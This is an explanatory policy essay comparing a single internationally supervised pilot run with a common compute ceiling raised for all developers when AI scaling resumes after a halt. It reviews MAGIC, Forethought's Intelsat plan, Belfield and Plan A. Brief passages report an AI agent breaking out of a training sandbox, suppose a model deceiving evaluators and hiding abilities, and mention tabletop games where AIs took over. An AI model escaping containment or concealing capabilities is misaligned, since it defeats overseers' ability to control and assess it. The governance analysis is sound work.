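# One supervised run first, or all developers at once: how to take each step when AI scaling resumes

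## The question of who trains first after a halt

Staged resumption is a proposed way to resume larger artificial intelligence (AI) training runs after governments have agreed to halt them. States would raise the permitted size in steps, taking each step only once tests and other evidence had persuaded them that it was safe enough. At each step, they could give the first run to a single internationally supervised project and hold back all other developers until states had studied the result, or they could raise the limit for all developers on the same day. This choice determines how many untested systems are created at once and who controls them.

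### Training runs, FLOP and weights

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Developers start with a vast set of adjustable numbers, called weights, whose initial values are close to random. Software feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicted each next piece, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of these predictions, the model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to the attempts that scored well. The final weights are the model. They fit on ordinary storage, and anyone who has them, including a thief, can run the model without paying to train it again.

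Developers measure the size of a training run by its compute, the amount of arithmetic it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP) such as single additions or multiplications. FLOPS, with a capital S, means operations per second and measures hardware speed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a design for a worldwide halt, gives typical figures from regulatory proposals of 10²⁵ FLOP for a first ceiling on a run and 10²⁰ FLOPS for a limit on a computing cluster's capacity.

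Multiplying FLOPS by the number of seconds a run lasts gives its total FLOP. Suppose a data centre holds 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, for a total of 10²⁰ FLOPS. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that half of this capacity does useful work. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the centre performs about 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run three times as large needs three times the chips, 300 days, or some combination of more chips and more time.

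Regulators care about training compute because it is a proxy for capability, or what a model can do. Al Ramiah and colleagues call it a key determinant of capability and cite an estimate that the compute behind top models grew 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, begins its case for checking compute with the point that advanced AI requires it. Compute is also a practical measure because a developer can state the size of a run before it begins, whereas nobody can test a model until it exists. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* traces governments' use of the measure from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, to the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Those thresholds place extra duties on developers who cross them, which is much less strict than a ceiling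 that forbids crossing.

A known weakness of the proxy is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, so a fixed FLOP limit allows more capable models over time. The think tank CNAS (March 2024) put the doubling time of this algorithmic efficiency at eight to nine months for language models, against seven months for the compute in large training runs. Tripling takes about 1.6 doublings, so a threefold rise in permitted compute equals roughly eleven months of growth at the pace of early 2024. If the limit stayed fixed and research continued, efficiency gains alone would have the same effect as that threefold rise in thirteen or fourteen months. These rates are old, and AI systems that help with AI research would probably shorten that time.

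Al Ramiah and colleagues accept the point and would have an expert panel revise the threshold regularly, tightening it when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. This complicates staged resumption, because the panel might have to lower the FLOP threshold to hold capability steady and then raise it to take a step.

### What a halt and a gate would involve

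A halt here means stopping training runs above a set size. Existing models can stay in use, and research can continue. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted by Andrea Miotti and a colleague, would impose such a halt mainly through a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above a compute limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe how a halt could be enforced. Chips could carry built-in caps on FLOP or stop working without a renewed licence, a global registry could track chips from factory to user, and export controls and production quotas could restrict who obtains them. They expect the system to fail if states leave out the hardware, the tracking or the law, and they concede that some of the hardware is not ready.

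A cruder version needs almost no preparation. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation from the forecasting group AI Futures, suggests that a government could order companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers, which would leave none for training. It describes this as a stopgap until better rules allow training to resume, and warns that companies could stockpile data for later use and that their staff would go on finding efficiencies. The first run after a halt would draw on everything developers had learned in the meantime, so its effective jump could be a good deal larger than the official step in FLOP.

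The gate is the decision that allows training at the next compute level, which is the most computation one run may use at a given stage. It has to come before training, not just before release, because a model can do damage inside the company that is building it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capability. In September, OpenAI suspended both the training and the testing of its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of a training sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

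There is far less agreement on what evidence should open a gate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration. AI Futures proposes that independent assessors with employee-level access quantify the danger, and gives an example limit of about 1% existential risk per company per month. The group calls this limit enormously high and compares it with the American aviation rule of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours.

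There are serious doubts about whether any such evidence can justify ending a halt. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject capability tests as the main trigger for a halt because tests cannot account for failures that nobody has foreseen, and the same objection applies to tests used to end one. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found no reliable proof that current safety methods will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), argues that even if resuming were safe, nobody knows how to obtain strong evidence of it, and nobody is likely to find out soon. If he is right, every decision to resume will rest on partial knowledge, so it matters a great deal who trains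 first.

### Two designs and five developers

In a simple example, five licensed developers remain after a halt: two American, two Chinese and one European. Licensed developers are companies or state laboratories that the agreement authorises to train near the limit. All five are capped at C, the level at which the halt froze them, and the states are now considering a step to 3C.

In the pilot-run design, only one project may train at 3C at first. It might belong to a consortium, a body that several states own or govern and that carries out or commissions training runs. The project trains a single model under international supervision on the territory of a host state, while the five developers remain at C. Evaluators then examine the finished model, and the states decide whether to clear the level. If they do, the five become followers and may start their own runs at 3C. If they do not, only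 one model exists at that level, and its weights are in one place. Each level therefore requires two decisions, one to start the pilot run and one to admit the followers, and the agreement has to cover what happens to the weights in between. Several published plans for a single international AI project resemble this design but have different purposes.

The parallel-step design sets a common ceiling, a single upper limit for every licensed developer at a given time, and raises it from C to 3C for all five on the same date. This takes only one decision, gives no developer a legal head start, and requires no consortium. However, the evidence behind the decision comes entirely from models at C or below, because no one has lawfully trained anything larger. Developers with more chips can also finish the same run sooner. A run that takes 100 days on 300,000 of the chips described above takes most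 of a year on 100,000. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a policy scenario from AI Futures, is the published proposal closest to this design.

Four tests apply to both designs. Safety depends on how likely a run at 3C is to do serious harm, how many such runs are under way before anyone has studied one, and how much other developers could learn from a cautious first run. Fairness among states depends on whether Washington, Beijing and the European capitals would each accept the order of training, given what the party that goes first may gain. Concentration of power is a separate test because a project that holds the only weights at 3C has an advantage over its rivals even if every state consented to the arrangement. The verification burden is the work inspectors must do to confirm that nobody has trained above the permitted level or before the permitted date. Improving a design on one test can make it worse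 on another. Holding back four of the five developers might make the step less dangerous but still be unacceptable to their governments, so the pilot run in this example goes to a project outside the five.

### The political setting in 2026

Only specialists discussed this question, as a hypothetical, until the summer of 2026, when staff at the leading companies took up the broader problem of how to control the pace of AI development. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of July 2026 that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed by September, asks the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They argue that the companies may be close to automating AI research, that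 capabilities could then advance faster than human understanding, and that competition deters any one company or country from slowing down alone. They do not call for a halt. One signatory, Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, also warns that a badly implemented scheme could make matters worse.

OpenAI's leaders came closer to the idea of steps. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes their two principles, that the limits should evolve and that progress past "successive capability thresholds" should require proof of sufficient safeguards. The second principle is in effect a gate. Constantin notes that the proposal does not say where the first limit should sit, who would check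 compliance or what would follow a breach. Downes concludes that the proposal amounts to no limits at all, which is harsh, though a rule without those details could not bind anyone. Altman and Brockman also do not specify the order of training. Shared limits for every laboratory suggest a common ceiling, but if each company may pass a threshold as soon as its own safeguards suffice, the five developers would cross one by one, in an order that no government chose.

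Their preferred measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, rather than compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested it about a week earlier as a basis for "common limits" that developers would not cross until their ability to monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece and would make them look closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to correct. It probably is, but two rival states would still have to agree on the correction. A limit on FLOP avoids that dispute, but better algorithms would let developers train more capable models within the same limit.

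Governments have moved more slowly. On the same day as OpenAI's post, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its four guardrails: human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good ends. Independent checks would be useful for any gate, but none of the four guardrails sets a compute level or an order of training. So far, the compact is only one government's aim.

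The existing commitments are voluntary. At the end of September, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Anthropic has voluntarily delayed its next model by six weeks (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Washington and Beijing have a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

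Amodei's essay also shows that the premise of a halt is far from widely accepted. He wants speed limits on AI that improves itself, and coordination with China, but he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. As of early December 2026, no international halt is in force, and no states have agreed to either a supervised pilot run or a common ceiling that rises in parallel steps.

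## A single run under international supervision

A pilot run here means one that meets four conditions. First, nobody else, including the operator's other teams and the host state's own laboratories, may train at its compute level until the states have ruled on the result. Second, supervisors from several states can stop the run even if the operator and the host state want it to continue. Third, a rule written before training starts sets out what evidence would allow other developers to follow, who judges that evidence and by what date. Fourth, the operator's exclusive right to train at that level is temporary.

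The operator's exclusive access has to end even if the states refuse to let other developers follow. In that case, the states close the level to everyone, including the operator, and lock the model away. If the treaty ended exclusivity only after a successful run, the operator could benefit from a failed one. Suppose evaluators catch the 3C model deceiving them, and the states refuse to let the five developers follow. If the operator could keep using the model, it would have the only system at 3C for as long as the refusal lasted.

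Several better-known arrangements meet only some of these conditions. A permanent monopoly bans other runs, but it never ends and has no rule for letting other developers follow. Foreign inspectors at a national project may have full access but no power to stop the run. A laboratory that several states own together may have excellent supervision and still leave other developers free to do their own runs.

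### A shared laboratory for middle powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shared laboratory for "bridge powers", countries with good researchers, useful data and some computing capacity, but too little to keep up with the United States and China alone. It estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. A bridge power must either depend on foreign models, knowing that suppliers can cut off access, or limit its use of them and fall behind. By pooling chips, data and staff, these countries could train a competitive model of their own. They might also win back researchers, since 87 of the 100 most-cited people in machine learning come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

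American and Chinese companies would carry on training as before, so in the five-developer example the laboratory would be a sixth developer at 3C. It could still operate a pilot run, and being neither American nor Chinese would help. But holding the other five back would require a separate treaty. The laboratory would also need more chips. In October 2025, by Abecassis and colleagues' figures, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. A run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times the size of the earlier 100-day example, would take about 380 days on all of these chips at half of capacity. The 100,000-chip data centres that the European Union is planning would shorten this considerably.

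### MAGIC, a monopoly without an end

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), proposes a consortium whose central feature is that it would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. The American plan of 1946 would similarly have reserved dangerous nuclear work for an international authority. Signatory states would order cloud companies to refuse any other training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The argument for a monopoly is that a system may gain abilities quickly during training, so testing only finished models would be too late, and supervisors would have to be present throughout the run and able to abort it.

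MAGIC's researchers would start by trying to build provably safe systems as capable as the largest existing models. If they succeeded, they would slowly build more capable ones, and if they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. This condition is very strict, but it applies only to MAGIC's own next run. Hausenloy and colleagues give no rule for admitting anyone else and no date on which the monopoly lapses, and they leave aside whether states would agree to it. Their limit would also require a developer halted at 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to go back to runs about 430 times smaller.

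As one option, Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a middle tier, in which runs below the prohibited size but above a lower threshold would need close national oversight. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) develops this idea. It would reserve training above a "moratorium threshold", which again starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, for MAGIC. Between that and a lower "danger threshold", companies could train if they convinced a regulator certified by MAGIC that the extinction risk was acceptably low. Below the danger threshold, they would need no permission. MAGIC would set and update the moratorium threshold, and the signatories would meet at least once a year to discuss changes to it.

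Miotti's proposal could accommodate a rule for followers with little redrafting. Once MAGIC had trained and studied a model at 3C, it would raise the moratorium threshold to 3C, and licensed developers could apply to train up to it. Miotti mainly intends changes to the threshold to account for better algorithms, which make a given amount of compute more dangerous, so the threshold would usually be lowered. MAGIC would also have a conflict of interest, because it would decide how long its own monopoly lasts. A pilot-run treaty would do better to give that decision to the member states or a separate regulator.

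Hausenloy and colleagues also point to a danger that would apply to any pilot run. Researchers looking for safer designs might learn how to get the same capability from a smaller model, and anyone who applied the method to the largest models could make them far more capable. MAGIC would therefore vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from signatory states. Followers waiting at C will want to know everything the pilot run taught its operator, but some of it might let them match a 3C model without exceeding C.

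### An Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill treats the monopoly as temporary. His plan, "Intelsat for AGI", appears with a draft treaty in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from the research organisation Forethought. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends it as a precedent because the United States could have built the system alone but gained from sharing it. The United States kept most of the votes, needed some allied support for important decisions, and reached an agreement within two years by postponing the permanent terms.

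The founders of the AGI project would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. Other states, including China, could buy in later. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would get 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries that keep to the rules 10%. The remaining 23% would go on sale in stages, and companies could buy shares but not vote. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and, in Forethought's summary though not in its draft treaty, the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Without that consent requirement,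 the United States could make major decisions alone at the outset if unsold shares carry no votes, because its 52% would be 67.5% of the 77% of equity already allocated.

The list of major decisions includes the choice of company, the constraints on the model's values, its deployment and any release of its weights, but not permission for others to train. So by default a simple majority would decide who followed and when, which means that the United States would decide. Under the draft treaty, members may train above 10²⁷ FLOP only if the organisation approves and can verify that they are not giving the model the ability to automate AI research in any meaningful way. A follower could match the project's compute and still have to forgo automating AI research, the capability that matters most.

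The project would also speed up scaling by funding training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. At the seven-month doubling time for training compute that CNAS reported in 2024, a tenfold jump equals almost two years of growth. Forethought accepts the faster scaling because a project far ahead of its competitors can slow down, or stop for some months, at the most dangerous points. MacAskill would "gladly trade earlier-AGI" for that control. Bigger runs would also make the project attractive to the companies it needs. He adds that the opportunity may be brief, since a leading run could cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade and governments might be unwilling to pay several times that.

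After a worldwide halt, most of this argument no longer applies. The treaty already holds every licensed developer at C, so a project that trains at 3C has a lead by law, and a tenfold step would only produce a less familiar system to study. The argument still has some force if developers can evade the halt. A covert run close to 3C would erase a small lead, and the pilot's supervisors might then feel pressed to hurry.

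### What Belfield means by a pilot

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketches a partnership of the American government, allied democracies and leading Western companies. One phase is a "pilot project", but the paper uses the term differently, to mean the partnership's own first computing cluster and training run. The pilot's main purpose is to show that the partnership can work, though it could also set an example of careful risk assessment and testing. Private developers may train at the same level at the same time. If the pilot goes well, the partners would buy the next generation of chips and train the next model, and only then try to bring the remaining private and national projects into their own.

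International supervision is also weak. Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions after notifying or consulting its allies, because formal voting could end in gridlock or with the United States outvoted. Allies could object or leave. Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries share the cost and the United States gets first access to the most advanced capabilities. China would not be a member, but the partnership might share information with it, or even accept inspections, to show that no secret run was under way. To China, this would look like an American national project with foreign inspectors and some allied funding.

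### Operator, site and weights

The three plans for a joint project differ on almost every practical choice.

| | MAGIC, from Hausenloy and colleagues | Intelsat for AGI, from Forethought | Allied partnership, from Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The consortium's own scientists | One or more hired companies | Companies in partnership with governments |
| Site | A neutral country, such as Singapore | Half the compute in the United States, half in other founding states | The United States |
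| Who can stop a run | The consortium | The leadership of every founding member, through kill switches | In practice, the American government |
| Weights | Inside a facility cut off from the internet | Encrypted parts with each founder, if feasible; two-thirds must agree to unlock them | One central service, or copies with licensed bodies in member states |
| End of exclusivity | None given | New terms within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if sooner | Older chips go to others when newer ones arrive |

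A consortium with its own scientists would not depend on any company, but it would have to recruit them from the few organisations that know how to train at this scale. Hiring a company avoids this recruitment problem. Belfield doubts that nationalisation is a realistic alternative, since buying the companies would cost trillions and expropriation would meet fierce legal and political opposition. But a hired company would gain an advantage over its rivals, because its engineers would learn what works at 3C while the rivals are still at C, even if the weights never leave the project. Hausenloy and colleagues would bar MAGIC's scientists from similar work after they leave. A milder rule might be enough for a contractor, such as keeping the pilot team apart from the company's own laboratory until the followers start.

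A neutral site reduces the host state's control over the run, and Singapore has strong relations with both Washington and Beijing. One obstacle is that a small state would struggle to supply enough electricity. Belfield expects a run of 10²⁹ FLOP, far above 3C but conceivable by 2030, to need 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Splitting one run among several countries would avoid dependence on any single host, but in an experiment that Belfield cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way. A scattered cluster is also harder to guard and inspect. Even a project with data centres in many countries would therefore probably carry out each large run in one of them.

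Miotti also proposes that regulators practise stopping runs, which would be useful and take little effort. Every few months they would stage an emergency, contact the developer and time how long the shutdown took. Supervisors of a pilot run could do the same with a small run before starting the real one. If the host state obstructed the drill, they would find out before there was a 3C model to fight over.

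If the supervisors let copies of the weights out before the gate decision, they can no longer close the level to everyone. Once the 3C model is cleared, the five developers could receive copies and adapt them for their customers instead of ever training their own. Belfield compares the idea to a central plant that makes low-enriched uranium and sends it to power stations under international inspection. Sharing copies would avoid creating five more systems at 3C, but every copy would have the same flaws, and thieves would have more places to steal the weights from.

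### Exclusivity one level at a time

No published plan appears to give one project the exclusive right to train at a single compute level and end that right with a test. Belfield's proposal for allocating chips comes closest. In a later phase of the partnership, manufacturers would sell it the newest AI chips first, or sell them to nobody else, "for a specified period". When the next generation arrived, the partnership would pass its older chips to licensed companies and agencies in member states. Belfield expects a new round every one to two years, so each generation of hardware would bring a short monopoly at the frontier and then wider access. But the handover would happen when new chips arrived, regardless of how the model turned out. The scheme also would not ban others from training, so a company with enough older chips could lawfully train at the same level in the meantime.

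The monopoly Forethought proposes has an end date but covers the whole approach to AGI. The project aims to build superintelligence, among other things, and may do so before permanent terms are due, in which case the right to follow might be worth little. The satellite precedent is more encouraging. Intelsat's interim agreements ruled out separate regional systems but obliged the United States to reopen negotiations, which it did in 1969. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and created a procedure for setting up separate systems. The United States accepted this schedule in 1964 partly because all sides expected its technological lead to shrink. Forethought concedes that a state expecting its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to make such a bargain.

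A rule for one compute level would have to be more exact. It might give evaluators 90 days from the end of training to report and the states another 30 to vote, after which the other licensed developers could start at 3C on a fixed date. The hard case is a deadlock in which the states miss the deadline to vote. If the other developers were then admitted automatically, a state eager to train could block the vote to let them in. If they were kept out while the operator went on using the model, the host state could benefit from blocking the vote. Keeping them out and locking the weights until the states decide would remove both incentives, but it would leave an expensive model idle, and a state that wanted no further scaling could still stall indefinitely.

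### An American company in Texas

Suppose the operator is an American company with a data centre in Texas. A treaty board with American, Chinese and European members supervises its run at 3C, and every other developer stays at C. This can still be a pilot run even though the company and the site are American. But the ban on other runs must also cover the company's second data centre in another state and any American government laboratory.

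The power to stop the run is harder to secure. Suppose that on day 40 the evaluators find signs that the model is hiding abilities from them. The board votes to halt, but the US government orders the company to continue. If the board has only a treaty clause, it can only protest. Even if its inspectors stood beside the power supply, they would be on American soil, and federal agents could remove them. Chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed, already proposed for enforcing a halt, could give the board more control. Belfield describes a system in which chips start a large run only after all the parties have approved it. If each day's licence needed signatures from the US, China and the EU, any of them could end the run within a day by refusing to sign, though some of the necessary hardware is not ready.

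If every member has a veto, any member could also use it for sabotage. Forethought's proposal can give every founding member a kill switch because all the founders are American allies. With China on the board, a rival could stop run after run for reasons unrelated to safety. One compromise would let any member pause training for a week or two but require a majority vote to end the run, provided that no single state controlled the majority. The board would also need to control the saved weights. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so a company that lost access to its chips partway through a run could otherwise take the latest copy to another data centre and resume.

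The Texas project is a pilot run if the board has those powers, a written rule covers the developers who follow, and the exclusivity ends. If the board can only inspect and report, the project remains an American one that other countries observe. A consortium in Singapore with its own scientists and a perfect shutdown system would not be running a pilot either if its charter never let anyone else train at the same level.

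## Parallel steps under a common ceiling

A parallel step raises the permitted compute level for every licensed developer on the same date. From then on, each may train up to the new level without waiting for another developer's results or for evaluators to clear another developer's model. The agreement can still require every developer to pass its own safety checks, and a developer that fails them will start late.

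### One ceiling, one date, unequal chips

A parallel step gives developers the same ceiling and the same starting date, but it does not give them the same compute. If the agreement lets the two American companies in the earlier example train at 3C from January and the other three from July, all five end up under the same ceiling, but the American companies have a legal head start of six months. If instead the halt froze the Chinese companies at half of C and the agreement triples every limit in January, everyone starts together, but the American companies may train at 3C and the Chinese companies only at 1.5C. Neither is a parallel step, although a diplomat could describe either as equal treatment.

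The amount of compute a developer uses depends mainly on how many chips it has. The table lists made-up chip counts for the five developers and the time each would need for one run. As before, each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and does useful work half the time.

| Developer | Chips | One run at 3C | One run at 10C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger American company | 300,000 | 100 days | 333 days |
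| Smaller American company | 200,000 | 150 days | 500 days |
| Larger Chinese company | 75,000 | 400 days | 1,333 days |
| Smaller Chinese company | 50,000 | 600 days | 2,000 days |
| European company | 30,000 | 1,000 days | 3,333 days |

If all five start a 3C run on 1 January, the larger American company finishes in April and the larger Chinese company in February of the following year. Evaluators who took 90 days could report on the American model seven months before the Chinese run ended. A ceiling of 10C would lengthen every gap in proportion. Only the larger American company could then finish within a year, and its lead over its nearest foreign rival would grow from 300 days to 1,000. It would in practice be the pilot, although the step would still be parallel in law.

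If only one company had enough chips to train at 10C, its run would be a pilot without most of the safeguards. Foreign supervisors might have no power to stop it. The other four developers would already have permission to train at 10C, so bad results would not bar them from doing so unless the states agreed to lower the ceiling again. The company would lose its exclusivity as soon as a rival obtained enough chips, whatever the evaluators had found.

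Smaller steps reduce the problem. The states could also refuse to raise the ceiling beyond what at least one developer in each bloc can reach in a year. That limit is about 2.7C for the American and Chinese companies in the table, but 1.1C if Europe counts as a bloc, which would be a very small step. Alternatively, the states could limit the speed of each run. Al Ramiah and colleagues' typical cap of 10²⁰ FLOPS on a cluster would hold each run to 100,000 of these chips. Both American companies would then need 300 days for a 3C run, only 100 fewer than the larger Chinese company would need, though the larger American company could do three such runs at once.

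### The design of AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed plan for a rising common ceiling is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario running to 2040 from the AI Futures Project, which is headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) released it on 9 July and called it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far better than people at every kind of thinking) from 2030 to 2040.

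The two sides make their deal in 2029. Frontier development then stops for about six months while they set up the means of checking on each other, as Kokotajlo explains in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Scaling resumes in January 2030, though that date is flexible, according to *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a list of open problems that the AI Futures Project published a day after the scenario. The January date assumes that both sides have become confident that they can prevent the theft of weights, and they could stay paused if they were not. So the scenario's first gate depends at least partly on security, which inspectors can examine without training anything new.

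*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the clearest description of the ceiling. Alexander wrote parts of the scenario but speaks only for himself in this piece. The United States and China first move nearly all AI chips, 98.5% by the group's estimate, into licensed data centres that each side can audit. Existing companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek train their models there and continue to sell them. One ceiling limits how capable the models may be, and the two countries raise it at the same time and rate. Other states join later as observers with little or no vote. They follow the same rules and in return get data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

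Companies must publish their training code and algorithms, though they keep their weights and customers' data private. Newcomers can therefore copy the leaders, and dozens of companies around the world catch up. But Kokotajlo says in the 80,000 Hours interview that the United States keeps its lead in chips throughout. A low enough ceiling would make that lead matter less in determining who has the most capable model. The Americans would use their extra chips to serve more customers or do more runs of the same size.

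The two governments each regulate their own companies, with no world regulator above them. Each can see what the other allows and presses it to change any rule that seems dangerous. In the scenario, the Consortium is the regulatory arrangement that grows out of this. The common ceiling is therefore two national ceilings that the governments keep equal by negotiation.

In the scenario, states also use tradable permits to limit the growth of computing capacity to one doubling a year. If the largest permitted run grew at the same pace, a threefold step would take about 19 months. Alexander's main argument against going more slowly is that arms control agreements tend to collapse, so the two countries should get what they want from this one within a decade or two.

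The ceiling stops rising around 2035. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, describes a near-total pause in the growth of AI's cognitive abilities once AI matches top human experts at almost all tasks. Alexander explains that the pause comes at this level because developers could keep such models inside guarded data centres and have other AIs watch everything they do, which would not work with a superintelligence. Huge numbers of these expert-level AIs then work on alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its developers intended. If they fail, the pause can continue indefinitely.

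### A ceiling on capability or on compute

Plan A's ceiling limits capability, while a parallel step as defined here limits compute. Under a compute ceiling of 3C, a company whose methods are twice as efficient as its rivals' could train a model that they would need 6C to match. Under a capability ceiling set at what the rivals can get from 3C, it would have to stop at 1.5C. A capability ceiling tracks danger more closely, but regulators would have to predict a model's capability from the planned compute and methods, or test the model repeatedly during training and be ready to stop the run.

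The plan's designers want progress to come from more computing power and would restrict work on better algorithms. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author, gives two reasons. Algorithms leak to secret projects, whereas guards and inspectors can keep hold of chips. Plentiful compute also lets companies use safer but less efficient training methods and still reach the ceiling. But the extra data centres could speed up a race if the deal collapsed, a danger the group calls "dry tinder". It proposes putting new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival power could easily attack them and the owner would destroy them before it did.

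Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, objects to adding this compute at all. *Suggestions For Further Work* responds with a possible variant that would limit capability mainly by limiting compute and would also be easier to enforce. This variant would be a parallel step in the strict sense.

Kokotajlo has a little evidence against a crude version of a common ceiling. His group has run about a hundred tabletop games in which people act out an AI crisis. In roughly two of them, the players restricted compute without learning what anyone used it for. They kept cutting it, so few researchers could work with advanced AIs and alignment hardly progressed. Then a new administration removed the limits, companies raced ahead, and the AIs took over. Two games show only what the players found plausible, but they illustrate how a ceiling can hold for years without producing any of the evidence that would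 justify raising it.

### Why Plan A has many developers

Kokotajlo's main reason is that a single dominant project would give whoever controlled it power over everyone else. Other reasons concern how a step works. In Alexander's account, AIs from other companies and countries watch each model for signs of misbehaviour. If a pilot project has trained the only model at 3C, its independent monitors must be models trained at C, which may miss what a stronger model is doing. This is a disadvantage of the pilot run, but a parallel step does not remove it at once, because the first model to finish at 3C in the table has no equal for 50 days.

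*Five counterintuitive insights* also argues that a single regulator overseeing secret projects would either hold information it could not discuss with outside experts or know so little that it could set only coarse rules, such as compute caps. It adds that when research is public, a company's rivals and independent auditors can look for faults in its systems, and national regulators can compare their rules and negotiate until they match. Companies would also have less reason to race, since competitors could soon copy any advance.

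Companies could copy each other's safety techniques too, so none would profit from inventing one. The co-author prefers large public subsidies as a remedy. Another suggestion is to let a company with a new safety technique deploy more capable models than its rivals for a time. This would undermine the common ceiling. If the company had to train those models above everyone else's limit, its reward would amount to a private pilot run.

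The argument assumes governments will leave AI in private hands. Csaba Tóth, a reader who commented on the launch post, doubts they would if they believed superintelligence was coming. If the US and Chinese governments each took over their countries' AI companies, the same ceiling could still apply to the two state laboratories, but few independent developers would be left to check each other's work.

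AI Futures Project has not ruled out having only one project develop frontier AI. *Suggestions For Further Work* lists a "CERN for AI" among the plans that might compete with Plan A. Under this plan, one international project would develop frontier AI while regulation kept all others substantially behind. Nobody has yet worked out such a plan in detail comparable to Plan A, so the case for many developers still rests on general arguments.

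### The MIRI draft, a ceiling meant to stay put

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also start with a deal between the United States and China and one set of limits for everyone. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Their draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs in a band below that, and allows smaller runs without permission. The halt would last until developers can build superintelligence without catastrophic risk, which might take decades. The draft has stages, but they lead from today's world into the halt.

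Scher and colleagues object to Plan A because, they argue, nobody knows how to align advanced AI, including regulators and any international standards body, so a careful official has no sound basis for approving the next step. *Five counterintuitive insights* replies that a long pause at a low level of capability may waste the extra time, because lessons from weaker AIs may not apply to stronger ones. Its author puts the chance of a great future at 95% if states follow Plan A's path well for ten years, 50% with a ten-year slowdown that relies on harsh compute caps alone, and 20% with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, and the 95% assumes good execution, which is most of what the two sides disagree about. Kokotajlo is more pessimistic and gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A.

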